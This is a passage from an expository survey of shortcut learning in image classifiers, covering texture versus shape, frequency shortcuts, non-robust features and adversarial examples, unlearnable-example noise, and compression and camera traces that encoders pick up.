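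Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University made a much larger comparison, testing people and more than 200 networks of many designs (Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026). The study appeared in the journal *iScience* on 17 September 2026 (Voss, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, 2026). The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of the object, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. The errors included classifying a cat as a "crossword puzzle" (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen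 von Formen*, 2026).

The comparison covered a broad range of networks, so the weakness is unlikely to be limited to one family of models. The comparison doesn't show whether architecture or training is responsible, because the networks were already trained and differed in many ways at once.

| Test | What the picture contains | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | The shape of one class and the texture of another | Which cue wins when they disagree |
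| Suppression | An ordinary object with one cue weakened | How much the model needs that cue |
| Silhouette | An outline filled with black | Whether shape is enough without texture |
| Anagram | The same pieces in two arrangements | Whether the model can use the arrangement |

Most of these results are compatible. A network can follow texture when the cues conflict, do fairly well without texture because small parts are still recognisable, and fail on a silhouette that has few distinctive parts. The main disagreement is over the word "biased". Burgert and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that texture is the main cue in ordinary photographs, but don't suggest that networks use shape as people do. Texture and local shape are both properties of small regions, and there is considerably stronger evidence that standard convolutional networks depend too much on small regions than that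 they depend on texture in particular.

### An image as a sum of waves

Texture and shape are hard to separate cleanly, which is one reason some researchers describe images by spatial frequency instead. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it goes through across the picture.

Take a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 4, 3, 4. It is the sum of three simpler rows:

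- a constant brightness: 5, 5, 5, 5
- a coarse wave: 3, 0, −3, 0
- a fine wave: 1, −1, 1, −1

Removing the fine wave leaves 8, 5, 2, 5, a smoother version of the same row. In a full image the waves also have a direction, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each one. The result is a map called the spectrum, which has 50,176 entries per colour channel for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Setting some entries to zero and reversing the calculation produces a filtered image that contains only the remaining waves.

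Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail. This division differs from the one between shape and texture. A sharp outline needs high frequencies as well as low ones, and the texture of a pebble beach seen close up can be coarse.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, studied frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They first tested whether networks always learn low frequencies before high ones, as earlier work on predicting continuous quantities had suggested. They built artificial images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. The networks learned to recognise that class first, even when its band was the highest, so the order of learning depended on how distinctive the frequencies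 were.

Photographs gave similar results. In a set of ten ImageNet classes, zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird pictures were weak at almost every frequency. A ResNet-18 learned both classes earlier than most others. The frequencies the network relied on could correspond to a texture, as for container ships, or to a shape, as for Siamese cats. Larger networks and common kinds of augmentation, including the repainted pictures of Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, did not fully prevent frequency shortcuts.

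### Searching the spectrum

The 2023 method finds these sets by removing one frequency at a time and recording how much the network's loss rises. This can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing either one makes little difference. The method would also take an estimated 8,500 hours on one graphics processor to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

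Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, cut this to 220 hours with a search that goes from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the spectrum into large blocks, 56 entries wide. Draw many random subsets, each containing 60% of the blocks.
2. For each subset, filter a sample of training images so that only its frequencies remain. Run them through the trained network and record the average loss for each class.
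3. For each class, keep the subsets with the lowest loss, since these frequencies do most to help the network name that class.
4. Divide the surviving subsets into smaller blocks, draw 60% of those at random, and repeat. The blocks shrink from 56 entries to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2.
5. After the sixth stage, take the best subset for each class. It contains about 5% of the spectrum, because 0.6 multiplied by itself six times is about 0.047.
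6. Filter the test images of that class with its subset, and count the share that the network still names correctly.

A class counts as subject to a frequency shortcut if the share in the last step exceeds a chosen threshold. The search can show that a small set of frequencies is enough, but it doesn't try every combination, so failing to find such a set doesn't prove that none exists.

On the ten-class set, the new search found a subset that let the network recognise 90% of oxen and 88% of airliners. With the older method's subsets of about the same size, the network recognised only 2% and 8%. The older method did slightly better on zebras, with 80% against 70%.

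With all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-18 recognised more than 90% of the images filtered to 5% of their spectrum for only one class, "window screen". It recognised 94% of the filtered window screens but only 66% of the unfiltered ones. For many other classes, it recognised almost none of the filtered images.

Wang and colleagues interpret the window-screen result as a sign that the shortcut kept the network from learning more meaningful features. But the filter itself may produce the answer, because a picture reduced to a few waves often looks like a regular pattern, as a window screen does. The 2023 study found that filtering pictures of other classes with the frequencies for "Siamese cat" made the network more likely to call them Siamese cats. That study therefore counted false positives as well as correct answers, but the newer method's threshold uses only correct answers.

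A test with related animals raises the same doubt. Wang and colleagues gave the ten-class network pictures of tabby cats and counted "Siamese cat" as correct. The network gave that answer for 27% of the complete pictures and 89% of the filtered ones. The tabbies may contain the frequencies that the network associates with Siamese cats, or the filter may make the network give that answer for almost any picture. Testing the network on filtered pictures of unrelated objects would help distinguish these explanations.

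A frequency shortcut can also rely on a relevant cue, such as a zebra's stripes, which are a good way to recognise the animal.

### When the frequencies survive

Wang and colleagues then compared the classes that had frequency shortcuts with the rest on several altered test sets.

| Test images | What changes | Accuracy on shortcut classes compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs collected in the same way | Higher |
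| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and similar effects | Higher |
| Adversarial images | Tiny changes calculated to cause errors | Higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Lower |

The pattern makes sense if most of these shortcuts correspond to textures. A dugong's skin texture is still visible in new photographs and under moderate noise, but a cartoon might leave it out. Adversarial changes can reverse non-robust features, which are patterns that people would not notice changing, while leaving visible texture largely intact.

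The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look, because classes with shortcuts were already easier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and that advantage may carry over. The ImageNet-R result is more informative because the networks did better on the shortcut classes than on the others in ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, but worse in the renditions.

A strong frequency shortcut doesn't always prevent a network from learning other features. CCT, a compact network that combines convolution with a transformer, had the most shortcut classes of the four networks tested. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs (80.6% against 80.1%) but more accurate on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). For its strongest shortcut classes, it also did better on complete images than on filtered ones, so it was using other features too. CCT and ResNet-50 differ in too many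 ways to attribute CCT's robustness to its shortcuts.

### Coarse cues in fine textures

Hidden cues can be coarse patterns as well as fine detail such as the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found models relying on coarse patterns in tasks where people want them to use fine detail. They studied six kinds of image, including tissue under a microscope, fabrics, ground surfaces and satellite photographs.

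They used the discrete cosine transform to split each image into waves, then removed the waves in order of frequency. For each amount removed, they trained a new network and tested it on images filtered in the same way. Removing middle or high frequencies had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 10%, even on test images from the same source as the training data. On CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

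In a second test, Şirin and colleagues removed one frequency component at a time from the test images. Networks trained on complete images depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers associate with shading and camera effects. Networks trained without those frequencies used a wider range.

Availability is a likely explanation. In typical photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a wave with 2 cycles across the image is about 20 times as strong as one with 40. In the simple linear model of the first training step, a cue's initial contribution grows with the square of its size, so if both waves were equally predictive, the coarser one would initially contribute about 400 times as much.

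This stretches the usual definition of a shortcut, because the rule already does worse than an available alternative on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Şirin and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term more broadly. The gain shows that the networks had been underusing helpful fine detail, but it doesn't show that the coarse waves were spuriously correlated with the labels. Strong coarse variation could also make training harder simply by obscuring the finer signal.

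Tests on altered images provide some evidence that networks rely on coarse cues. Artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks on texture tasks by up to 70%, while a mild blur, which removes high frequencies, had little effect. When Şirin and colleagues filtered low frequencies out of the foggy test images, accuracy improved by up to 40%. Part of that improvement probably has nothing to do with what the network learned, because the filter would have removed much of the fog itself.

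In another experiment, they used natural backgrounds instead of artificial fog. They trained networks on photographs of objects in four settings, such as grass or water, and tested them in a different setting. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one combination of settings and 4% in another, and had similar effects in seven more. Grass or water fills much of a photograph with nearly uniform colour, so some background shortcuts in ordinary photographs may also rely on low frequencies.

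## Can a network learn from patterns too faint for people to see?

The main evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an image of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an imperceptible change. An image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data, and often into the same wrong answer. Fitting noise in one training set, which many researchers assumed was the cause of such errors, would not explain why the same image fools several networks.

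In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that adversarial changes work by altering faint patterns that really do predict the label in ordinary image collections. They call these patterns non-robust features and argue that networks learn them because training rewards anything predictive.

### Useful and robustly useful features

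Their definitions cover two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0, where E is the average over the data. On average, the feature agrees with the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted small changes δ. The agreement survives even if an opponent picks the worst change for each image.
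- A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

If a feature f is a weighted sum of pixel values, the worst change of size ε lowers y · f(x) by ε times the length of the weights. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and the length of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose two features have an average agreement of 0.6, and ε is 0.5. One is a strong pattern of light and dark that varies a lot between images, so weights of length 0.2 are enough to give it a variance of 1. Its worst-case agreement is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which makes it robustly useful. The other is a faint pattern that varies 50 times less, so it needs weights of length 10. Its worst-case agreement is 0.6 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.4, although it predicts the label just as well on unaltered images.

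### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether faint patterns are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which little else was informative. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random-label version, the target is any class at random. In the shifted-label version, it is always the next class on the list, so the target for every dog is "frog".
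3. Alter the image in 100 small steps that make the network more confident in the target class, keeping the total change to a size of 0.5 or less. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, that is about 2 of the 255 brightness levels.
4. Replace the label with the target class. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
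6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet grouped into nine classes, allowing a larger change for the larger images.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
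| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The random labels are almost unrelated to what the images visibly show, so the new network had little to learn from except the faint changes. The shifted labels are a harder test because they follow a visible rule. For example, every image that looks like a dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned this rule would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it often relied on the faint frog pattern instead of the visible dog.

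### Leaks, copies and bugs

The altered images may still contain visible cues. A small change towards "cat" can also make an image slightly more catlike in ways that people could recognise if the change were larger. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8% after training on the shifted-label set. At least part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-label set therefore comes from robust features. The 43.7% from the shifted-label set is better evidence that networks can learn from patterns people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed that set partly to rule out such leaks.

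*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises another objection, that the new network may just be copying the old one through its answers, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. In their view, it copies the features, which is what they had claimed.

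Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing. The method alters an image so that one network chooses the target class while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still choose the right one. A newly trained network chose the target class for only 0.8% of these images, compared with 52.1% of images altered in the usual way.

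Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of image. After training on the usual kind, the new network got 23.7% of ordinary test images right. After training on the new kind, it got 2.5% right and gave the shifted class 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible rule. This also weakens the copying objection, since the labels on the new images matched the old network's answers just as closely.

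Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist, not that every adversarial example depends on them. But the experiment shows that whether a network relies more on faint or visible patterns can vary. Even with the usual images, Nakkiran's network gave the shifted class more often than the right one (40.4% against 23.7%). With a different limit on the changes, the right class was slightly more common (33.2% against 27.3%).

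Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task with no faint pattern to exploit. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. It is possible to classify these images with a rule that tolerates changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, but a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

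In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They altered CIFAR-10 images to fool one network, then measured how much the predictions changed in four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If those predictions barely changed, the alteration had exploited a quirk of the first network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

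| Largest change per pixel value | Share of successful attacks that barely affected the other networks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

"Barely" here means less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. Very weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly alter patterns that all five networks respond to. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. With images designed to fool only one network, like Nakkiran's, the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

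There is now good evidence for both kinds. But the five networks shared a design, a training method and a dataset, so we can't tell from their agreement whether a pattern would affect a different kind of learner.

### Other ways of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with methods that learn from images without labels. They used the same type of training set as Ilyas and colleagues. Each image in such a set is a randomly chosen photograph, altered until an ordinary network's inner layer responds to it as it would to a different photograph. It still looks like the first photograph but has the label of the second. Ordinary training on such images gave Ilyas and colleagues 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

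For comparison, Li and colleagues made a robust version using an adversarially trained network, which is trained on images with small changes chosen to cause the most error. They then trained encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, in three ways: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. They tested the encoders by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the object from the encoder's output.

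Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with natural images. Across these three methods and ordinary training, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features.

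The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The non-robust images visibly show the wrong object, while the robust images resemble the object in the label, so an encoder that learns without labels is likely to represent the visible object and ignore the faint pattern. A tiny but meaningful detail could fail the same test if it did little to help a network fill in or clean up a picture. The experiment does show that a pattern can be very useful to a network trained on labels and nearly useless to other learners.

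### Are these features spurious?

Non-robust features still predict the label in new images from the same source, so in one common sense of the word they are not spurious. Under the task-based definition of Steinmann and colleagues, a faint trace of the camera would be spurious because it is irrelevant to recognising a cat, but a faint trace of whiskers would not. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish between these patterns, because both help predict the label on a test set from the same source.

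Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are fragments of meaningful ones, such as small parts of a dog's nose. People would not recognize these fragments by themselves. Other non-robust features could be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the object.

The researchers looked for fragments by training networks on the relabelled images and testing them on images rebuilt so that only the features of an adversarially trained network were informative. A network that had learned only dataset artefacts should do no better than chance on these rebuilt images. Results varied with the robustness of the network used to rebuild them.

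| Training labels | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | Rebuilt nine-class ImageNet (chance 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Shifted or otherwise permuted | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

Goh's objection about leaks applies to the results with random labels. With permuted labels, any visible features the network learned should lower its accuracy below chance, so the ImageNet scores are good evidence that some of the features are fragments. The CIFAR-10 scores are only slightly above chance. Neither result rules out dataset artefacts or shows how much they contribute, and Springer and colleagues say only that artefacts are not the whole explanation.

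Buckner argues that predictive success isn't enough to tell whether a feature is real. Besides signal and noise, Buckner describes artefacts, which come from an interaction between the data and whatever processes them. (Springer and colleagues use the word for quirks of the dataset itself.) A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. Non-robust features might similarly be products of how networks process images, or they might be real properties that people can't perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people.

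Buckner suggests three ways to make progress: classify these features and trace what produces each type, check whether different learning methods find the same ones, and test whether acting on a feature changes the thing it predicts. Buckner gives the example of a migraine aura that fails the last test. Sunlight flickering through one particular forest reliably set off the aura, and the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. Non-robust features did badly on the second test when Li and colleagues compared learning methods, which somewhat supports calling them artefacts.

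Whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may want the lens flare. This is close to the task-based definition of a spurious correlation. A pattern's faintness therefore isn't enough to determine whether it is an artefact.

### Planting faint noise

Researchers can plant a pattern they know is meaningless, which avoids the question of what the pattern means. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did this with noise so that people could publish photographs that others could not usefully train on. Their method alternates between briefly training a network on the altered images and adjusting the noise on each image to lower the network's loss. The noise changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The process stops when the network makes very few errors.

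The noise can be different for every image (individual noise) or the same for all images in a class (class noise). With noise on every training image, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images fell from about 95% to 19.9% with individual noise and 16.4% with class noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, class noise reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. Once the noise brings the loss on an image close to zero, almost no gradient is left for learning what the image shows, much as in gradient starvation.

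Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property shared by this noise and other kinds made for the same purpose. ("Availability" here refers to whether others can use the data, not to how easily a model can extract a feature.) They fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone, and it matched 91.5% to 100% of the training labels, depending on the kind of noise. When they fitted it to the clean photographs, it matched only 49.9%. The classes of noise were therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries were nearly enough to divide them.

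To test whether this property was enough to create a shortcut, they made noise without using a network or the photographs at all:

1. Give each class its own corner of a many-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner for its class.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and put the patches together to make a picture.
4. Scale the picture down until its typical pixel value is about 6/255, and add it to the photograph.

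This took less than three seconds for all of CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for Huang and colleagues' noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images scored 13.5% on clean test images, down from 94.7%. The labels were correct and the objects were as visible as before, so the network did not use features it could easily have learned.

These results are consistent with the finding that networks favour large cues, because a pattern's size depends on the whole image and not on how much any one pixel changes. A change of 6/255 in each of 3,072 numbers has a total size of about 1.3, which is 55 times the change in a single number. The first-step formula squares this ratio, so the full pattern counts about 3,000 times as much as the same change to one number. The photographs vary far more than the noise does, but most of that variation doesn't separate the classes in any simple way, whereas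 the noise predicts the label perfectly and has a simple boundary.

Leaving out the patches gives a more direct test of availability. When Yu and colleagues let the noise vary independently from pixel to pixel, networks trained with random crops and flips still did well on clean images, even though the noise was just as strong and as closely tied to the label. Moving a picture by a pixel or two scrambles fine noise but leaves coarse patches mostly intact. Huang and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave each class its own random noise instead of optimised noise. The network learned useful features at first and lost most of its accuracy on clean images only later, so stopping after about 15 passes through the data avoided much of the damage.

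Adversarial training weakens the shortcut, as expected if the network is relying on a non-robust feature. A network trained this way on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached 79% accuracy on clean ones, compared with at most 58.5% for the ordinary data augmentation that Huang and colleagues tried. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise designed to keep the loss low even during adversarial training, so that it still protects the images.

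The shortcut does much less harm when some of the training images are clean. With individual noise on 80% of the training images, the network of Huang and colleagues still classified 86.9% of clean test images correctly, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached after training on the clean 20% alone. But when they put noise on every bird and left the other nine classes clean, the network failed on clean birds and did about as well as usual on the rest. Yu and colleagues found the same with other classes, with accuracy of 2.7% on a class with planted noise and 94.7% on the other nine. An accidental trace this faint could therefore greatly reduce accuracy on a class if it marked nearly every training image of that class.

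## Do camera settings and image compression act as shortcuts?

Cameras and the software that later processes their images leave faint, unintended patterns in every digital photograph. These metadata traces are unrelated to what the photograph shows, but they can predict its label if people photograph or process some subjects differently from others. "Metadata" usually means the Exif tags that a camera stores in the image file, which list settings such as the shutter time. Image classifiers normally receive only the pixels, so a setting can influence them only through the trace it leaves in those pixels.

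### How a photograph gets its marks

Some traces come from the camera's settings. The aperture, the size of the opening in the lens, affects how blurred the scene looks in front of and behind the subject. A longer exposure adds motion blur, and a higher ISO speed, which makes the sensor more sensitive to light, usually adds noise.

Software then adds its own traces. Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a picture and a blurred copy of it. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 10, 20, 20, averaging each pixel with its neighbours gives about 10, 13, 17, 20. Doubling the original row and subtracting the blurred one gives 10, 7, 23, 20, which puts a thin dark line on one side of the edge and a thin bright line on the other. Enlarging a picture creates new pixels that are averages of their neighbours, and shrinking it removes fine detail.

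JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss:

1. Separate brightness from colour. The setting called 4:2:0 stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, while 4:4:4 keeps all of it.
2. Cut the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and split each block into 64 waves, from coarse to fine.
3. Divide the strength of each wave by a step size from a list called the quantisation table, and round the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps.
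4. To display the picture, multiply the whole numbers by the step sizes again.

With a step of 10, compression rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of 10, so 37, 12 and 4 become 40, 10 and 0, and the weakest wave disappears. At high quality people can't see the effect of this rounding, but it repeats in every block of the picture. Saving the file again with a step of 7 changes the 40 to 42, so a picture compressed twice has different traces from one compressed once.

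### Colour fringes

*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) gave an early sign that networks use such traces. The researchers cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a network to tell which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. The task needs no human labels, and they hoped that a network could solve it only by recognising objects and their parts. They expected the network to also use lines and textures that continue from one patch to the next, so they left a gap between the patches and shifted each by up to 7 pixels.

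The network used a different shortcut. A lens focuses each colour slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image ends up a little smaller than the red and blue parts. If it is 0.1% smaller, the colours line up at the centre of the image but are misaligned by one pixel 1,000 pixels away. Edges therefore have thin green and magenta fringes that vary with the edge's position in the picture. A network that can locate both patches from their fringes can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

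Doersch and colleagues noticed that patches the network treated as similar sometimes came from the same position in their photographs, regardless of what they showed. They then trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the differences between green and magenta, the error rose to 0.321. Selecting the images with the lowest error makes any predictor seem more accurate, so the rise from 0.255 to 0.321 is better evidence than the comparison with guessing.

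Their remedy turns a greenish pixel with red 100, green 150 and blue 100 into a grey one with about 117 in each channel. Keeping only one colour channel per patch worked about as well. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler method that blurs the colours but leaves the brightness sharp. People are not very sensitive to fine colour detail, which is also why JPEG can store colour coarsely.

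A patch's position in the image directly affects its color fringes. In ordinary object recognition, the link between the label and the camera's artifacts is less direct, because whether an object is a cow does not directly affect the artifacts.

### What encoders retain

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) looked for these traces in 47 encoders. Of these, 24 were vision-language models such as CLIP, 11 had been trained to classify ImageNet images, and 12 were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from images without labels or captions.

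The researchers gave each photograph a random processing setting, such as one of six kinds of JPEG compression, and trained linear probes to identify the setting from an encoder's output. With the best vision-language encoders, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17% by chance for compression and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about these settings.

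Camera settings are harder to test because they correlate with the subject of the photograph, so a probe that seems to detect a long lens may be detecting birds. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif tags, used different photographers for training and testing, and hid the central 95% of every picture. Probes on all the vision-language encoders identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. Accuracy was higher when the whole picture was visible. The researchers suggest that seeing the subject helps, but the extra pixels also contain more of the trace left by the camera.

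An encoder can retain a trace that doesn't affect its results, so the researchers also tested object recognition. The classifier they used finds the ten training images most similar to a test image and takes their most common label. They changed which training images shared the test image's processing. Suppose the test image shows a cow, the most similar cow image has a similarity of 0.60, the most similar camel image has 0.55, and sharing a compression setting adds 0.08.

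| Images that share the test image's compression | Cow | Camel | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.63 | Cow |
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | Cow |
| Only the cows | 0.68 | 0.55 | Cow |
| Only the camels | 0.60 | 0.63 | Camel |

Accuracy changed little when all the training images had a different setting from the test image, or when their settings were random. For some encoders, it changed a lot when the setting was correlated with the class. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. A standard robustness test, which alters every test image in the same way, would miss most of this effect.

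Vision-language encoders were the most affected, followed by some supervised encoders, mainly those built on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

To test the effect of the camera, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given one. One encoder that was otherwise almost perfect fell below 85%. People might notice some of the differences between the cameras, such as colour or lack of detail, since the older ones date from 2004 to 2014.

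Self-supervised encoders probably do better because of their training. Many learn to match copies of an image after random changes to colour and sharpness, which disturb the traces. When the researchers added random colour changes, greyscale and blur to the training of a CLIP-style model, it retained much less information about processing, and processing affected recognition much less. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the vision-language model SigLIP retains less information about compression than its relatives, even though it was trained without such heavy augmentation.

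### Measuring the natural correlation

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders become sensitive to these traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is a correlation between the traces and the labels or captions in the training data. They measure it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible:

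V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of images, and m is one less than the number of categories in the smaller set. Each combination of categories has a value equal to the squared difference between its actual count and the count expected if the two sets were unrelated, divided by the expected count. χ² is the sum of these values.

Suppose 300 of 500 cow photographs and 200 of 500 camel photographs are heavily compressed. If compression were unrelated to the animal, the expected count in each of the four combinations would be 250, so each actual count differs from the expected count by 50. That makes χ² = 4 × 50² / 250 = 40, and V = √(40 / 1,000) = 0.2. If 475 of the cows stand on grass and 475 of the camels on sand, V for animal and background is 0.9.

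Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 between compression settings and class labels in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. Both values are small, and some of each may be noise. With 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images, randomly shuffled labels would still give a V of about 0.028. For ImageNet-21k, they would give about 0.04. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the underlying values are closer to 0.04 and 0.05.

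Four network designs were all more sensitive to traces after training on ImageNet-21k than after training on ImageNet-1k. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because ImageNet-21k also has more images and finer classes, and the training recipes differed slightly.

### Tying compression to the class

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence:

1. Define 22 compression settings, from 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 and two ways of storing colour.
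2. Assign one setting at random to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that about 45 classes share each setting.
3. Recompress every training image. With probability p, use the setting assigned to its class. Otherwise, pick one of the 22 at random.
4. Train a ResNet-50 on the result. Repeat this for seven values of p, from 0 to 100%.
5. Test each network on the original test images and on copies recompressed by the same rule as its training data.

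As p increased, accuracy rose on the recompressed copies. Accuracy on the original images did not drop noticeably when the correlation was weak, but it dropped significantly when the correlation was strong.

The compression setting can't identify a class by itself, because 45 classes share it, but it can help distinguish two classes that otherwise seem equally likely. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a husky or a malamute, and the two classes have different settings. If the picture has the malamute setting, the odds that it shows a malamute are 1 + 22p/(1 − p) to 1. The design also makes V equal to p, apart from sampling noise.

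| p | Cramér's V | Odds from the compression setting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 23 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 89 to 1 |

When the test images follow the same rule, these odds are justified, and using them prevents many confusions between similar classes. The compression of the original test images does not follow the rule, so a network that has learned to give the setting a weight of 89 to 1 will favour a class for no good reason, even when the object is fairly clear.

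Networks trained with higher values of p also retained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with their object recognition. With p at zero, a probe could barely identify the compression setting. It did better on a network trained on the original ImageNet, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the natural correlation between compression and class in that dataset. But recompressing every class with all 22 settings also works like data augmentation, which could have lowered the probe's accuracy even if ImageNet had no such correlation.

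Probes on the network's inner layers suggest that ordinary training picks up compression traces early and then discards much of the information. After two of the network's five blocks, probes could easily identify compression, whether or not the training data had a planted correlation. In deeper layers, this information faded in the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept getting clearer when the training data had a strong planted correlation.

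### Camera settings in LAION

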